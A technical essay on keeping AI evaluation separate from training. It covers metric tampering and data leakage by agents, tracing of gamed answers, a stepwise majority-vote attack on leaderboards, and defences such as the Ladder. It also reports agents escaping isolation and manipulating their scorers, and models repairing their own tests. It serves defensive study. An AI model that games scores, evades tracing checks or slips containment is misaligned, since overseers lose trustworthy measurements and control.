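If the two metrics disagree about the fresh guesses, the cause must be in the metrics. If they agree with each other but not with the reported score, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the result file, the list of photographs or the original guesses. The number of photographs the pipeline scored will show whether the list was shortened or the result file was overwritten.

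The evaluator must also check that both metrics scored the same items. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared format for evaluation results that includes a checksum for each question, so that other people can match up two sets of results. It uses these records to compare official and local scores for 42 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and sorts the disagreements into four patterns: mismatched examples, effects of the software that runs the model, randomness, and leftover differences in the answers. Only mismatched examples can affect a comparison of two metrics on the same saved set of answers.

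### Thirty disagreements in 1,000

Suppose the two metrics agree on 970 of the 1,000 guesses. Of the other 30, 24 pass only the pipeline's metric and six pass only the trusted one. In total, the pipeline's metric passes 818 guesses and the trusted metric passes 800, a gap of 1.8 percentage points.

Both metrics scored the same guesses, so chance in which photographs were sampled affects both scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. The comparison therefore depends on the direction of the 30 disagreements. An evaluator who instead treated 81.8% and 80.0% as scores from two separate samples of 1,000 photographs would probably dismiss the gap, because two such samples would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time even if nothing were wrong.

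A sign test measures how surprising that direction is. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either metric, the number favouring the trusted metric would behave like the number of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of six or fewer heads is the number of ways to choose up to six of the 30 tosses, divided by the number of possible sequences:

(1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 + 27,405 + 142,506 + 593,775) / 2^30 = 768,212 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0007

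An equally lopsided split in the other direction would be just as surprising, so the two-sided probability is twice this, or about 0.0014. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version, the exact McNemar test, for detecting whether a change has damaged a language model. The two-sided version suits this comparison better because a faulty metric can make a model look either better or worse.

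A probability of 0.0014 is good evidence of a systematic difference between the metrics, but not of anyone's intentions, because honest rules can be just as one-sided. Suppose the classifier writes its guess as a word and sometimes adds a full stop. The pipeline's metric removes punctuation before comparing the guess with the answer, and the trusted metric does not. If the answer is "dog", the pipeline's metric will pass "dog." and the trusted metric will fail it. This difference can never make the trusted metric pass a guess that the pipeline's metric fails, and it could easily account for all 24 of the guesses in the pipeline's favour.

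On RedSage-Bench, any output that matches an answer exactly also begins with that answer, so every disagreement between the exact-match rule and the looser prefix rule favours the prefix rule. Primus-Merged's scores imply that the rules disagreed on almost 80% of its outputs. A sign test on those disagreements would return a probability very close to zero, although nobody had tampered with anything. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar accident on a set of school mathematics problems. The filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text was misconfigured, and correcting it raised the score from 23.2% to 56.6% with no change to the output.

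The sign test also assumes that the 30 disagreements are independent. If one rule about full stops produced 24 of them, those 24 are really a single piece of evidence, and the figure of 0.0014 overstates its strength. With five disagreements or fewer, the two-sided probability cannot fall below 0.06, even if all of them favour the pipeline. The test is most useful for deciding where to look first when there are thousands of disagreements, because a person can read all of them when there are only 30.

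The reader should judge each guess against the written specification without knowing which metric passed it, and then find the line of code responsible for each disagreement. Both metrics may be wrong about some guesses, and the specification may not cover full stops. In that case, someone has to decide what the score is for. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared strict scoring with an AI judge on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The judge's marking raised LLaMA-3.3-70B's score by 4.9 points but dropped it from third to tenth of twelve models, because the others gained more. The paper argues that the strict score is the relevant one if a program will parse the model's answers, and the judge's score if the question is whether the answers are right. It recommends publishing both, which is sensible for published research, but a developer choosing which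 model to release should pick the rule before seeing either score.

Evidence of tampering has to come from something other than the gap, and the most useful source is probably the history of the metric's code. If the rule about punctuation was there before the training run began, it is very unlikely to have been meant to inflate that run's score. If the agent added it an hour before the run ended, someone should ask why, though the agent may have been repairing a real fault. A gap that affects only one model is weaker evidence than it looks, because extraction rules written in good faith also affect models very unevenly. The median shift was 1.3 points, but Primus-Merged's was 79.7.

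A small gap between two metrics' scores does not prove that the metrics are interchangeable, because opposite disagreements cancel out. Singh found such cancellation when comparing AI models with compressed versions of themselves. The two had identical accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

Singh also calculates how many items an evaluator needs to show that two results are close enough. If d is the share of items on which they disagree and m is the largest acceptable gap, the number is roughly:

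n = 6.18 × d / m²

The constant gives the test an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% error rate if the true gap is zero. If two metrics disagree on 3% of guesses, showing that their scores agree to within two points takes about 460 photographs. Showing agreement to within one point takes about 1,850, so the classifier's 1,000 would not be enough. Both numbers rise if the true gap is above zero. It is usually less work to fix the rules until the two metrics agree on every saved guess.

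### RewardHackingAgents: four access rules compared

Atinafu and Cohen's RewardHackingAgents is the most direct test of whether a trusted score and restricted access to data protect a training pipeline. The agent has to improve a model on one of three tasks: predicting credit risk from a table of figures, sorting photographs into ten categories, or judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each run starts in a fresh folder, and the system records every edit and which files the training code opens.

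Atinafu and Cohen ran each task under four access rules. Under the first, the agent could edit the metric and the training code could read the held-out data. The second protected only the metric, by computing the score from an untouched copy outside the folder. The third protected only the data, by blocking the training code from opening the held-out files. The fourth combined both protections.

The experiment also used three kinds of agent. A scripted attacker always tried both to tamper with the metric and to read the held-out data. A harmless control changed nothing, so any accusation against it would be false. Two types of "natural" agent were told to improve the score, with no suggestion that they should cheat. Every condition was run with two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B. Each combination of model and access rule had 120 runs with the scripted attacker, 120 with the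 control and 240 with the natural agents, for a total of 3,840.

| Access rule | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Natural agents' runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Metric protected | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Held-out data protected | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protected | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the scripted attacks on both models, either protection alone left the other route open every time, while the two together stopped every attack. Atinafu and Cohen put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 3% for each model, but that interval covers only the attacks in the script. Running the same script 120 times tests the protections' reliability well, but it is a poor way to find out whether an inventive attacker could get round them. They acknowledge that the two protections do not cover poisoned training data or an escape from the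 operating system's restrictions.

The controls produced no false accusations under any rule, partly because Atinafu and Cohen do not treat a mismatch between the reported and trusted scores as cheating without direct evidence, such as a changed checksum on the evaluation code or a logged read of a held-out file. They label a mismatch without such evidence inconclusive. With no protection in place, the two scores differed in seven of TinyLlama's 120 control runs (5.8%) and four of Qwen's (3.3%), although the control agent had edited nothing. Treating every mismatch as tampering would have produced 11 false accusations.

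Atinafu and Cohen suggest that noise in the benchmark, such as wrong labels or slight differences between copies of the data, may explain these mismatches. But when only the held-out data was protected, none of the 240 control runs had a mismatch, even though the pipeline could still report its own score. If mismatches were equally likely under both rules, all 11 would fall under the same rule only about once in 1,000 times. Something about unrestricted access to the data apparently contributed, and it would be worth finding out what.

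The results for natural agents need more caution. The agents tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of their runs and made no logged attempt to read held-out data during training. However, Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to the main evaluation script or to how it reports the score as attempted tampering, even a clumsy but innocent one. They also found that reported scores exceeded trusted ones by a substantial margin when agents could edit the metric, so many of the edits clearly had an effect.

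A tampering rate of exactly 50% is suspicious. The two types of natural agent ran equally often, so the rate would be exactly 50% if one type edited the evaluation script every time and the other never did. If each run instead had an independent 50% chance of tampering, exactly 120 of 240 runs would do so only about 5% of the time, and the same figure came up for both models. It would be best to check the results for each type separately before quoting the 50%. If one type accounts for all the tampering, the rate depends entirely on which agents took part, and adding a third type that never tampered would have cut it to 33%.

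The absence of recorded leakage may also understate the risk. The file log runs inside the training program and can miss reads by other programs that it starts. TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B are also very weak by current standards, and a weak model may not identify held-out data as useful. Most of the cheating by the much stronger agents in PostTrainBench was leakage. The results in RewardHackingAgents therefore don't establish that tampering is the more common danger.

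Protecting both the metric and the data increased the median running time by about 2% in the control runs. With natural agents, the increase was 25% to 31% whenever the metric was protected, and only a few per cent when just the data was. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to natural agents evaluating their models repeatedly, with extra checks each time. A pipeline that computes a trusted score only once, at the end, should therefore slow down much less. These figures don't include the work of writing a second metric, because the trusted score came from a clean copy of the original code.

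### Why both scores should stay on record

When Atinafu and Cohen protected the metric, they replaced the reported score with the trusted one. This stops a false score from reaching anyone who relies on it, but the two scores then always match, so a difference between them can no longer serve as evidence of manipulation. A changed checksum would still reveal an edit to the evaluation script, but not how far the edit moved the score. It would also miss manipulation that left the script alone, such as later code that overwrites the result.

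Replacing the reported score with the trusted one also hides unintentional errors. The 11 unexplained mismatches in the control runs were visible only because the system kept both scores. If a bug in a team's pipeline adds two points to every score and the system silently substitutes the trusted score, the team can go on using the faulty score to make decisions during training.

The evaluation side should save the reported score before computing the trusted one, in a separate field that the training side cannot edit. The team should use the trusted score to decide which model to release. It should keep the reported score next to the trusted one, along with the results for each item, the checksums of both metrics and its explanation for any difference between the scores.

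### Tracing where a submitted value came from

Comparing scores requires a second metric, but an evaluator can also examine the record of the agent's work to find out how the agent arrived at a number. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for doing this. The method takes each value in the agent's submission that matches the correct answer and searches for it in the record of the run. The table gives the paper's four labels. The paper applies the method to task answers, but an evaluator could trace a reported score in the same way, as shown in the right-hand column.

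| Label | Where the value appears | The photograph classifier's reported 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | In the output of a command that the agent ran | The evaluation script printed 0.95 |
| Given | In the instructions or in a file that the agent read | The instructions named 0.95 as the target |
| Typed | In text that the agent wrote by hand | The agent typed 0.95 into the result file |
| Ungrounded | Nowhere in the record of the run | The result file contains 0.95, with no trace of its origin |

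Some tasks allow the agent to answer directly, so a typed or ungrounded value is not always a cheat. Sediqin and colleagues therefore have an AI model vote three times on each unclear case. They call a run "gamed" only if the model finds, by majority vote, that the task required a computation and the agent didn't do one. Without a majority, the run counts as clean. Some cases need no judge, such as when an agent admits to hardcoding a value that it neither computed nor read.

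Sediqin and colleagues applied the method to 97 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. Among the first five models, the share of gamed runs ranged from 10.3% for Claude Opus 5 to 50.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three models tested later had rates from 6.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 43.3% (Grok 4.7). In most of the gamed runs, the agent had apparently written down a correct value without computing it. In one task about genetic variants, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for a value that it should have worked out but that also appeared in its instructions. When they repeated the task five times, the model got full marks on three attempts and zero on the other two.

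Sediqin and colleagues checked all 63 gamed verdicts for two of the models by hand and confirmed every one. That is good evidence that the method produces few false positives, but it doesn't show how much cheating the method misses. To measure that, they planted correct answers in runs that had passed as clean. The method flagged 36 of the 38 planted values that had no source in the record, but only two of the 45 that had been written by a program the agent ran. An agent can therefore evade the check by putting the number in a short script and running it, because the value then looks derived.

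In a training pipeline, tracing could expose an overwritten result file, because the metric's output would contain 0.80 while the submitted file contained a 0.95 that had been typed in. It would miss an edited metric, because the edited code does compute and print 0.95. Rescoring the model catches both. Tracing is still worthwhile where rescoring is slow or expensive, and it can help explain a mismatch that rescoring has found. Tracing needs a complete record of the run, stored where the agent can't edit it.

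Because the method never changes the recorded score, Sediqin and colleagues could also compare that score with a second grading, in which they ran each task's own grader again on the agent's saved output. Across the first five models, 36 of the 102 recorded passes became failures, while only eight recorded failures became passes. Five repeated gradings of the same output always gave the same verdict, so something must have changed between the original grading and the new one, perhaps the files or environment available to the grader. The comparison alone cannot establish whether any agent caused the change, although the one-sided pattern would look damning in a dispute about tampering.

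## How repeated evaluation leaks information back into training

Developers have to see a trusted score to use it, but every score they see gives them some information about the held-out answers. Suppose a team can submit answers to a test of 1,000 yes/no questions as often as it likes. It can change one answer at a time, and if the score rises by 0.1 percentage points, the new answer is right. After about 1,000 submissions, the team knows every answer without having broken into the evaluation environment or tampered with the metric.

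### A majority vote of random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs far fewer submissions and no skill at the task. A slightly stronger variant of it works like this on the same 1,000 questions:

1. Submit 100 lists of answers, each made by tossing coins, and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer in any list that scored below 50%, so that a list with 480 right answers becomes one with 520.
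3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the 100 lists now give, and toss a coin if they tie.

The final list scores about 60% on average, though its true accuracy is 50%. Blum and Hardt simulated their version with 12,000 labels, of which only 4,000 counted towards the reported score. On the other 8,000, the winning list did no better than chance.

The attack works because random lists don't all score exactly 50%. The number of right answers varies with a standard deviation of about 16, and the average distance from 500 is 12.6. After the reversals, an average list therefore has 512.6 right answers, and its answer to any one question has a 51.26% chance of being right. A single list like that is nearly worthless, but a vote among 100 of them is right much more often. For k lists and n questions, the expected score is approximately:

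Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean, so Φ(0) is 50%. The expression in brackets is the right answer's average lead in the vote, divided by the standard deviation of that lead. The average lead grows in proportion to k and its standard deviation only in proportion to √k, so using more lists raises the attacker's score. A longer test lowers it, because random lists then score closer to 50%. The factor 2/π appears because the average size of a chance deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. With k = 100 and n = 1,000, the expression is 0.252 and the score is 60.0%.

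| Random lists submitted | Expected score, 1,000 questions | Expected score, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.2% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| 1,000 | 78.8% | 60.0% |

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. This leaves about half the votes, and with 100 submissions the attack reaches about 57%. They also prove that the attack still works when scores are rounded, as long as the announced scores are accurate to within 1/√n. For 1,000 questions that is 3.2 percentage points, so rounding to whole percentages does not prevent the attack.

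Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that attacks through repeated evaluation need no access to the test items, so keeping the items secret doesn't prevent them either. A team could submit 100 models that each use a fixed formula to turn a photograph's pixels into an arbitrary answer, and then one model that takes their vote. A hand-off limited to declared files would let all of these models through.

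More categories make the attack harder. Feldman and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. They attacked ImageNet, whose test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories, starting from the outputs of a model that was right about 75% of the time. Their best attack gained about three points with 5,000 submissions. For a yes/no test with the same ratio of submissions to questions, the formula gives a gain of ten points.

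### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, announces a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. The evaluator fixes a margin, say two points, and handles each submission in four steps:

1. Score the submission privately.
2. Compare the result with the best score announced so far.
3. If it is better by more than the margin, announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
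4. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

If the best announced score is 80%, a model that scores 81.3% and one that scores 74% are both reported as "80%". A model that scores 82.6% is reported as "82%". Someone submitting random lists would see the same number almost every time, so they would not know which lists to reverse.

The guarantee covers the best score on the board. With k submissions, n test examples and a suitable margin, the error in that score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas reporting exact scores allows an error of order √(k/n). A hundred times as many submissions can multiply the error from exact scores by ten but barely changes the guaranteed bound. Hardt (2017) added randomness in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improving the bound's dependence on test size from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4.

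The proof works by counting. The best score can rise by the margin only so many times, so a team could receive relatively few sequences of replies and build few models in response to them. A large test is unlikely to give any of those models a badly wrong score. The argument is sound, but the bound it gives is loose. For 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows an error of more than 30 points at 95% confidence.

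A stricter version in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) does better. It returns a single bit, "improved" or "not improved", and stops after 50 submissions or seven improvements. About 14 million sequences of replies can lead to the seventh improvement, which is few enough for a useful bound. With 5,000 test items, the best model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, the margin at the seventh improvement is 10.5 points.

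Honest competitors lose little under the Ladder, at least in one replay. Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 real submissions from a competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, through a version that sets its margin automatically. Only a few places in the top ten changed. The simplest setup, one Ladder per team, assumes that nobody competes under several names.

### The reusable holdout

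Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, take a different approach, in which the evaluator uses the training data to avoid saying much about the held-out data. For each submitted model, the evaluator does the following:

1. Compute the model's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, blurred by a little random noise, return the training score.
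3. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with noise added, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Usually the team learns only that its training score holds up on the held-out set. The noise keeps any single held-out example from having much influence on the answers, a property known as differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is then close to the true value. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of models that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

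The reusable holdout was tested on random data. There were 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label from two equally likely classes. An analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its ordinary held-out score was over 63%, although the true accuracy of any classifier on such data is 50%. The reusable holdout gave estimates within about four percentage points of the true accuracy.

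That experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. As stated, the theorem needs about 55 million held-out examples to answer 100 queries to within five points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use. The method is therefore better regarded as a sensible design than as a guarantee for a test of ordinary size.

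### Where the assumptions fail for large models

Large models often memorise their training data, which undermines the second step of the reusable holdout. If the photograph classifier gets 99% on its training photographs and 80% on new ones, the gap exceeds the threshold on every query, so each query uses up budget and the evaluator stops answering after ten. A language model's training text may contain nothing comparable to the test, in which case there is no training score to return.

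Both guarantees also assume that the held-out examples are independent random draws from the population of interest. Benchmark questions are often hand-picked, and many belong to groups that a model gets right or wrong together. A thousand such questions may measure performance only as precisely as a few hundred independent ones. Even if the test were perfectly protected, its score would measure performance on questions like those in the test, which may differ from what users ask.

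The most serious failure is that the answers may reach the model by routes other than scores. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that if a language model saw the test data in its original training, no limit on feedback can close that side channel. They banned pre-trained models on tasks such as ImageNet for a similar reason, and suggest using data collected after the model's training ended.

Many tests are also too small for the one-bit rule to give a tight guarantee. On the 448 questions of GPQA, it would guarantee the seventh improvement only to within about 16 points.

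### How much searching agents overfit in practice

Ordinary developers do not submit random lists, and reusing a test set has done less damage in practice than it could in the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that someone who uses the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder algorithm voluntarily.

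Agents seem to behave similarly if they can't read the test. Bertran and colleagues had agents built on Claude Opus search for good models on eight datasets, sometimes making several hundred attempts. Scores on the data that guided the search stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. Replacing exact scores with the one-bit reply did not hurt final performance on any of the eight datasets.

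Bertran and colleagues then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on those examples was more than 10% better than on unseen data. The researchers could detect this overfitting without the unseen data. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens long, and asked it to reproduce the result. The fresh agent fell short in all 38 cases and in only six of the other 64. The test works because a short description can usually convey a real improvement but has no room for memorised answers. The agents cheated openly here, so the test may do worse against subtle overfitting.

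In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) found that much of what earlier work had called overfitting was noise. Their agents competed in 30 past Kaggle contests. When the agents measured their own progress on data splits they chose themselves, their average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed splits, hidden answers and scoring in a separate container, the figures were 71.8 and 76.0. The hidden evaluation used one set to guide the search and another to pick the final model, but picking with the first set worked almost as well, so the agents had evidently not fitted that set very closely. Lucky splits and bugs in their own scoring code had misled the agents that measured their own progress, and one such bug gave perfect scores whatever the data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that agents with more computing power may still overfit.

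Keeping the sign when measuring such gaps helps identify overfitting. *FML-bench* (2026), another study of research agents, compares how much an agent's best program improved on the validation data with how much it improved on the test data. A larger improvement on the validation data indicates overfitting. The benchmark also reports the absolute gap, which can be large without any overfitting because the larger improvement may be on the test data.

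Feedback that contains more than a score is much more dangerous. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 built training data around the questions its model had missed. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on Quran recitation data in which the failure report showed the agents the expected identifiers. For a second study, the experimenters removed the identifiers, let the agents optimise on 151 items, and themselves scored the finished programs on another 107.

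### Choosing between saved versions

A training run usually produces many checkpoints, and developers release the one with the best held-out score. On average, that score overstates the checkpoint's true performance, even if nobody has changed the training in response to it. For example, if 20 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best would score about 82.4%.

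Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If, for any two of the 20, one is right and the other wrong on 4% of photographs, the best would score about 80.8%. This inflation is small enough to ignore when choosing a checkpoint, but it matters more when the developers claim a one-point improvement over last year's model. They can avoid it by scoring the chosen checkpoint once on photographs they did not use to choose it.

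### Safety tests that steer the training

Selection is harder to correct for when the test is meant to show that a model is safe. Suppose a developer runs the same safety tests on every snapshot of a model in training, adjusts the training when a snapshot fails, and releases the first one that passes. The released model may behave well in general, or it may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. A sufficiently capable model might even recognise the tests and hide what it would otherwise do. Because passing was the condition for release, the released model would have passed in all three cases, so the pass is weak evidence that it behaves well in general.

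The best reply is that using a test to select models is different from training on it. In an example from the essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, one with the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with a new idea, nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass per 100 attempts, so the chance that a passing model is aligned rises from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead trains the model to pass, then according to the essay the chance would probably stay near 10%, because training may turn a detectable fault into an undetectable one.

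The reply is right about models that the developer discards, but snapshots of one run are not new ideas. If 20 snapshots of a misaligned model each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 88% of the time, and the chance that the released model is aligned would be only 11%. If all 20 passed or failed together, that chance would remain 50%. Real snapshots are somewhere in between. Starting again is also expensive for a large model, so the developer has a strong incentive to repair the model instead, which is much closer to training on the test.

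A commenter on the essay adds that training ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another gains little. The essay acknowledges that selection with a weak test raises a 1% starting chance to only 2%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to the essay, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when kept out of training, and that what a developer leaves out determines what it can still measure. Developers should therefore record which tests influenced training and base their case for safety mainly on the others.

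### What the evaluator can send back

An evaluator can limit the leak in four main ways, each of which takes some useful feedback away from the developers.

| Choice | What it limits | What developers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scores | Information in each reply | The size of a change, and which failed attempts came close |
| Query budget | Number of replies | Checks on small changes |
| Final set used once | Influence of earlier replies on the last score | Data they could have used for training or feedback |
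| Retired questions | How long leaked information stays useful | Direct comparison with old scores |

Coarse scores are less suitable for a mature model that improves in small steps, even though agents did well with one bit of feedback. With a two-point margin, a team that makes five real improvements of half a point each sees no change in its score until the fifth.

Stopping a determined attacker requires a very low submission limit. To keep the gain from the majority-vote attack to about two percentage points on 1,000 yes/no questions, the evaluator could answer only four submissions. A team trusted not to attack can reasonably have many more, but the limit should apply to the whole team and all its agents together, not to each account.

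When evaluators retire questions, they can publish them with their answers so that developers can study their mistakes. The replacements should come from the same source as the originals. Some benchmarks instead collect new questions that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on these benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

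The final set matters most when other people will rely on the score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the organisers never reported a score. If the evaluator reserves 500 of the classifier's 1,000 photographs for the final set, the standard error of each score rises from about 1.3 points to 1.8. Hambardzumyan and colleagues held back 20% of their labelled training data for their two hidden sets. If the model fails on the final set and the developers repair it in response, they need another unused set for the next attempt, so the evaluator should set aside several before training begins.

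## Why the separation is hard to maintain

A team that separates training from evaluation will keep finding good reasons to rejoin them. Sharing code and machines saves money, and when a test breaks just before a release, the quickest fix may be to ask the model being tested to repair it. If the team does keep training and evaluation separate, their metrics can diverge until they no longer measure the same thing.

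### One scorer for training and testing

Reinforcement learning and evaluation need nearly the same software, because both give a model a task and score its attempt. NVIDIA's *Evaluation*, a guide to the NeMo Gym toolkit, describes a benchmark as an environment set up for repeatable comparison. A team can use the same tasks, scoring code and software for running attempts to compare models, develop benchmarks and analyse training data. It can then use the evaluation results to decide how to train the model further.

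Using the same tasks for training and evaluation saves a lot of work, because the team writes and debugs each task only once and any fix applies wherever the task is used. The tools and rules are also the same in training and in the test, so a low score is less likely to come from an unfamiliar format.

When training and evaluation share a scorer, a fault in it distorts both in the same direction. Suppose a verifier for mathematics problems passes any answer that contains the right number somewhere. A model solves 600 of 1,000 problems, and on 20 of the other 400 it lists several numbers, including the right one, so it scores 62%. Training with this verifier rewards such lists, and soon the model gets credit for 200 of the 400 problems it cannot solve. Its score rises to 80%, although it still solves only 600. A separately written verifier that accepts only one final answer would give 60%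 before and after training.

A training team may also deliberately loosen a scorer to give partial credit, because a model that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. If the evaluation uses the same code, every model's score rises, and the new scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

An evaluation that reuses tasks and scorers from training environments also takes on their faults, which are common enough to matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, and during that time flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach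 a model to hide how it reasons. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations, and found other faults in code that had grown messy over time. Anthropic now requires rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification.

A team can avoid most of the danger by sharing the code that sets up tasks but keeping a separate scorer. For teams adopting outside benchmarks, NVIDIA recommends first reproducing a benchmark's published scores outside NeMo Gym, where possible, and then running the same models inside it, so that the team can tell a fault in the benchmark from a fault in the integration. The team should keep the outside copy and repeat the comparison whenever the shared scorer changes, because an initial match does not protect against later edits.

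### Shared services and open connections

Agents often need to install software during a task, and one internal package service can supply all of a company's experiments. This design is sensible because the agents then need no direct connection to public sites, but a service that several environments can write to also connects them to one another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation communicated through a shared package service and tried to manipulate the system that scored them.

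OpenAI is rebuilding the security of its research infrastructure on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine may already be compromised. The table lists the main changes.

| Change at OpenAI | Reason |
|---|---|
| Limit research machines to approved outside destinations | A workload with no internet connection of its own may still reach the internet through another system |
| Run high-risk code in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control | One failed barrier should not expose everything behind it |
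| Isolate, restrict or replace supporting services | A shared service can provide a way round the main barrier |
| Stop workloads and services from changing their own network limits | A compromised service could otherwise open a new connection |
| Test the barriers regularly with automated probes and tripwires | A control can stop working without anyone noticing |
| Build tools that halt evaluations by workload, agent or task | Staff need to stop every affected run quickly |

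OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents' activity spread to another company's systems. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would work as well in the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what the monitor needed to find.

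Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for holes if they have the same motivations. She is probably right about the strongest agents, and OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. Securing test environments is still worthwhile against accidents and less determined agents.

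Isolation can also fail without an attack. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests because a third party's evaluation environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration when it needed several layers of defence. It began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in one of those runs.

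Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test the hacking ability of its unreleased models to verify the configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment should connect only to the model and should not contain the access keys. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task will often look for another way to complete it. It has also retired shared internal services and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

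### Models that repair their own tests

Under time pressure, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, and also to analyse results and fix problems. The company disclosed this in the model's *System Card* (February 2026) and acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own capabilities.

Anthropic thought that the risk was not significant because it believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage risk, the company also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the company's assessment.

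The lack of evidence is a slightly circular argument, because some of the evaluations that found nothing may have run on infrastructure that the model had repaired. Anthropic did have other evidence, including reports from people using the model and tests by outside organisations. A bigger weakness is that all these arguments concern a model with a hidden plan. A model could distort its score without one, by making a plausible repair that turns some failures into passes. Opus 4.6 didn't need a long-term plan to cheat in PostTrainBench, although its job there was to raise a score, not to make repairs. Anthropic also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, which seems the most likely way for such a repair to get through.

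Anthropic's later reports describe more checks, and also more reliance on the models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic thought these errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's level of ability, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It was also increasingly using Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in the isolated environments meant to contain it. As Anthropic noted, this works only if the model doesn't deliberately overlook some of them.

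People at Anthropic review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for errors, security flaws and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Where possible, automated tests check the security rules themselves, for example by confirming that two machines can't exchange traffic if they shouldn't be able to. Such tests are particularly useful when an AI model wrote the code, because they can expose a bad change even if every reviewer misread it. But the reviews cover only some research code, because Anthropic's researchers merge it into the main codebase less consistently. A script written in a hurry to repair an evaluation could easily go unreviewed.

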